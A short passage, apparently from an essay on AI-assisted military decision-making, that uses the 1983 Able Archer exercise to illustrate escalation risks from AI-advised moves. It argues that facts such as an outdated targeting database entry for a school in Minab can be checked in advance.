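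Some decisions are harder to reverse than they look. In 1983, Soviet forces took unusual readiness measures during a NATO command exercise called Able Archer. A later American review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared the exercise concealed preparations for a real attack, according to Eurasia Review. Moving aircraft forward on an AI's advice may seem like a harmless precaution because they can fly home the next day, but the enemy may have reacted by then.

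The hardest decisions are both urgent and irreversible. Staff can save time on these by checking facts beforehand, because many of the facts behind an urgent decision are old. The school in Minab had its own walls and entrances by about 2017, so analysts had about nine years before the war to correct the database without delaying any operation.
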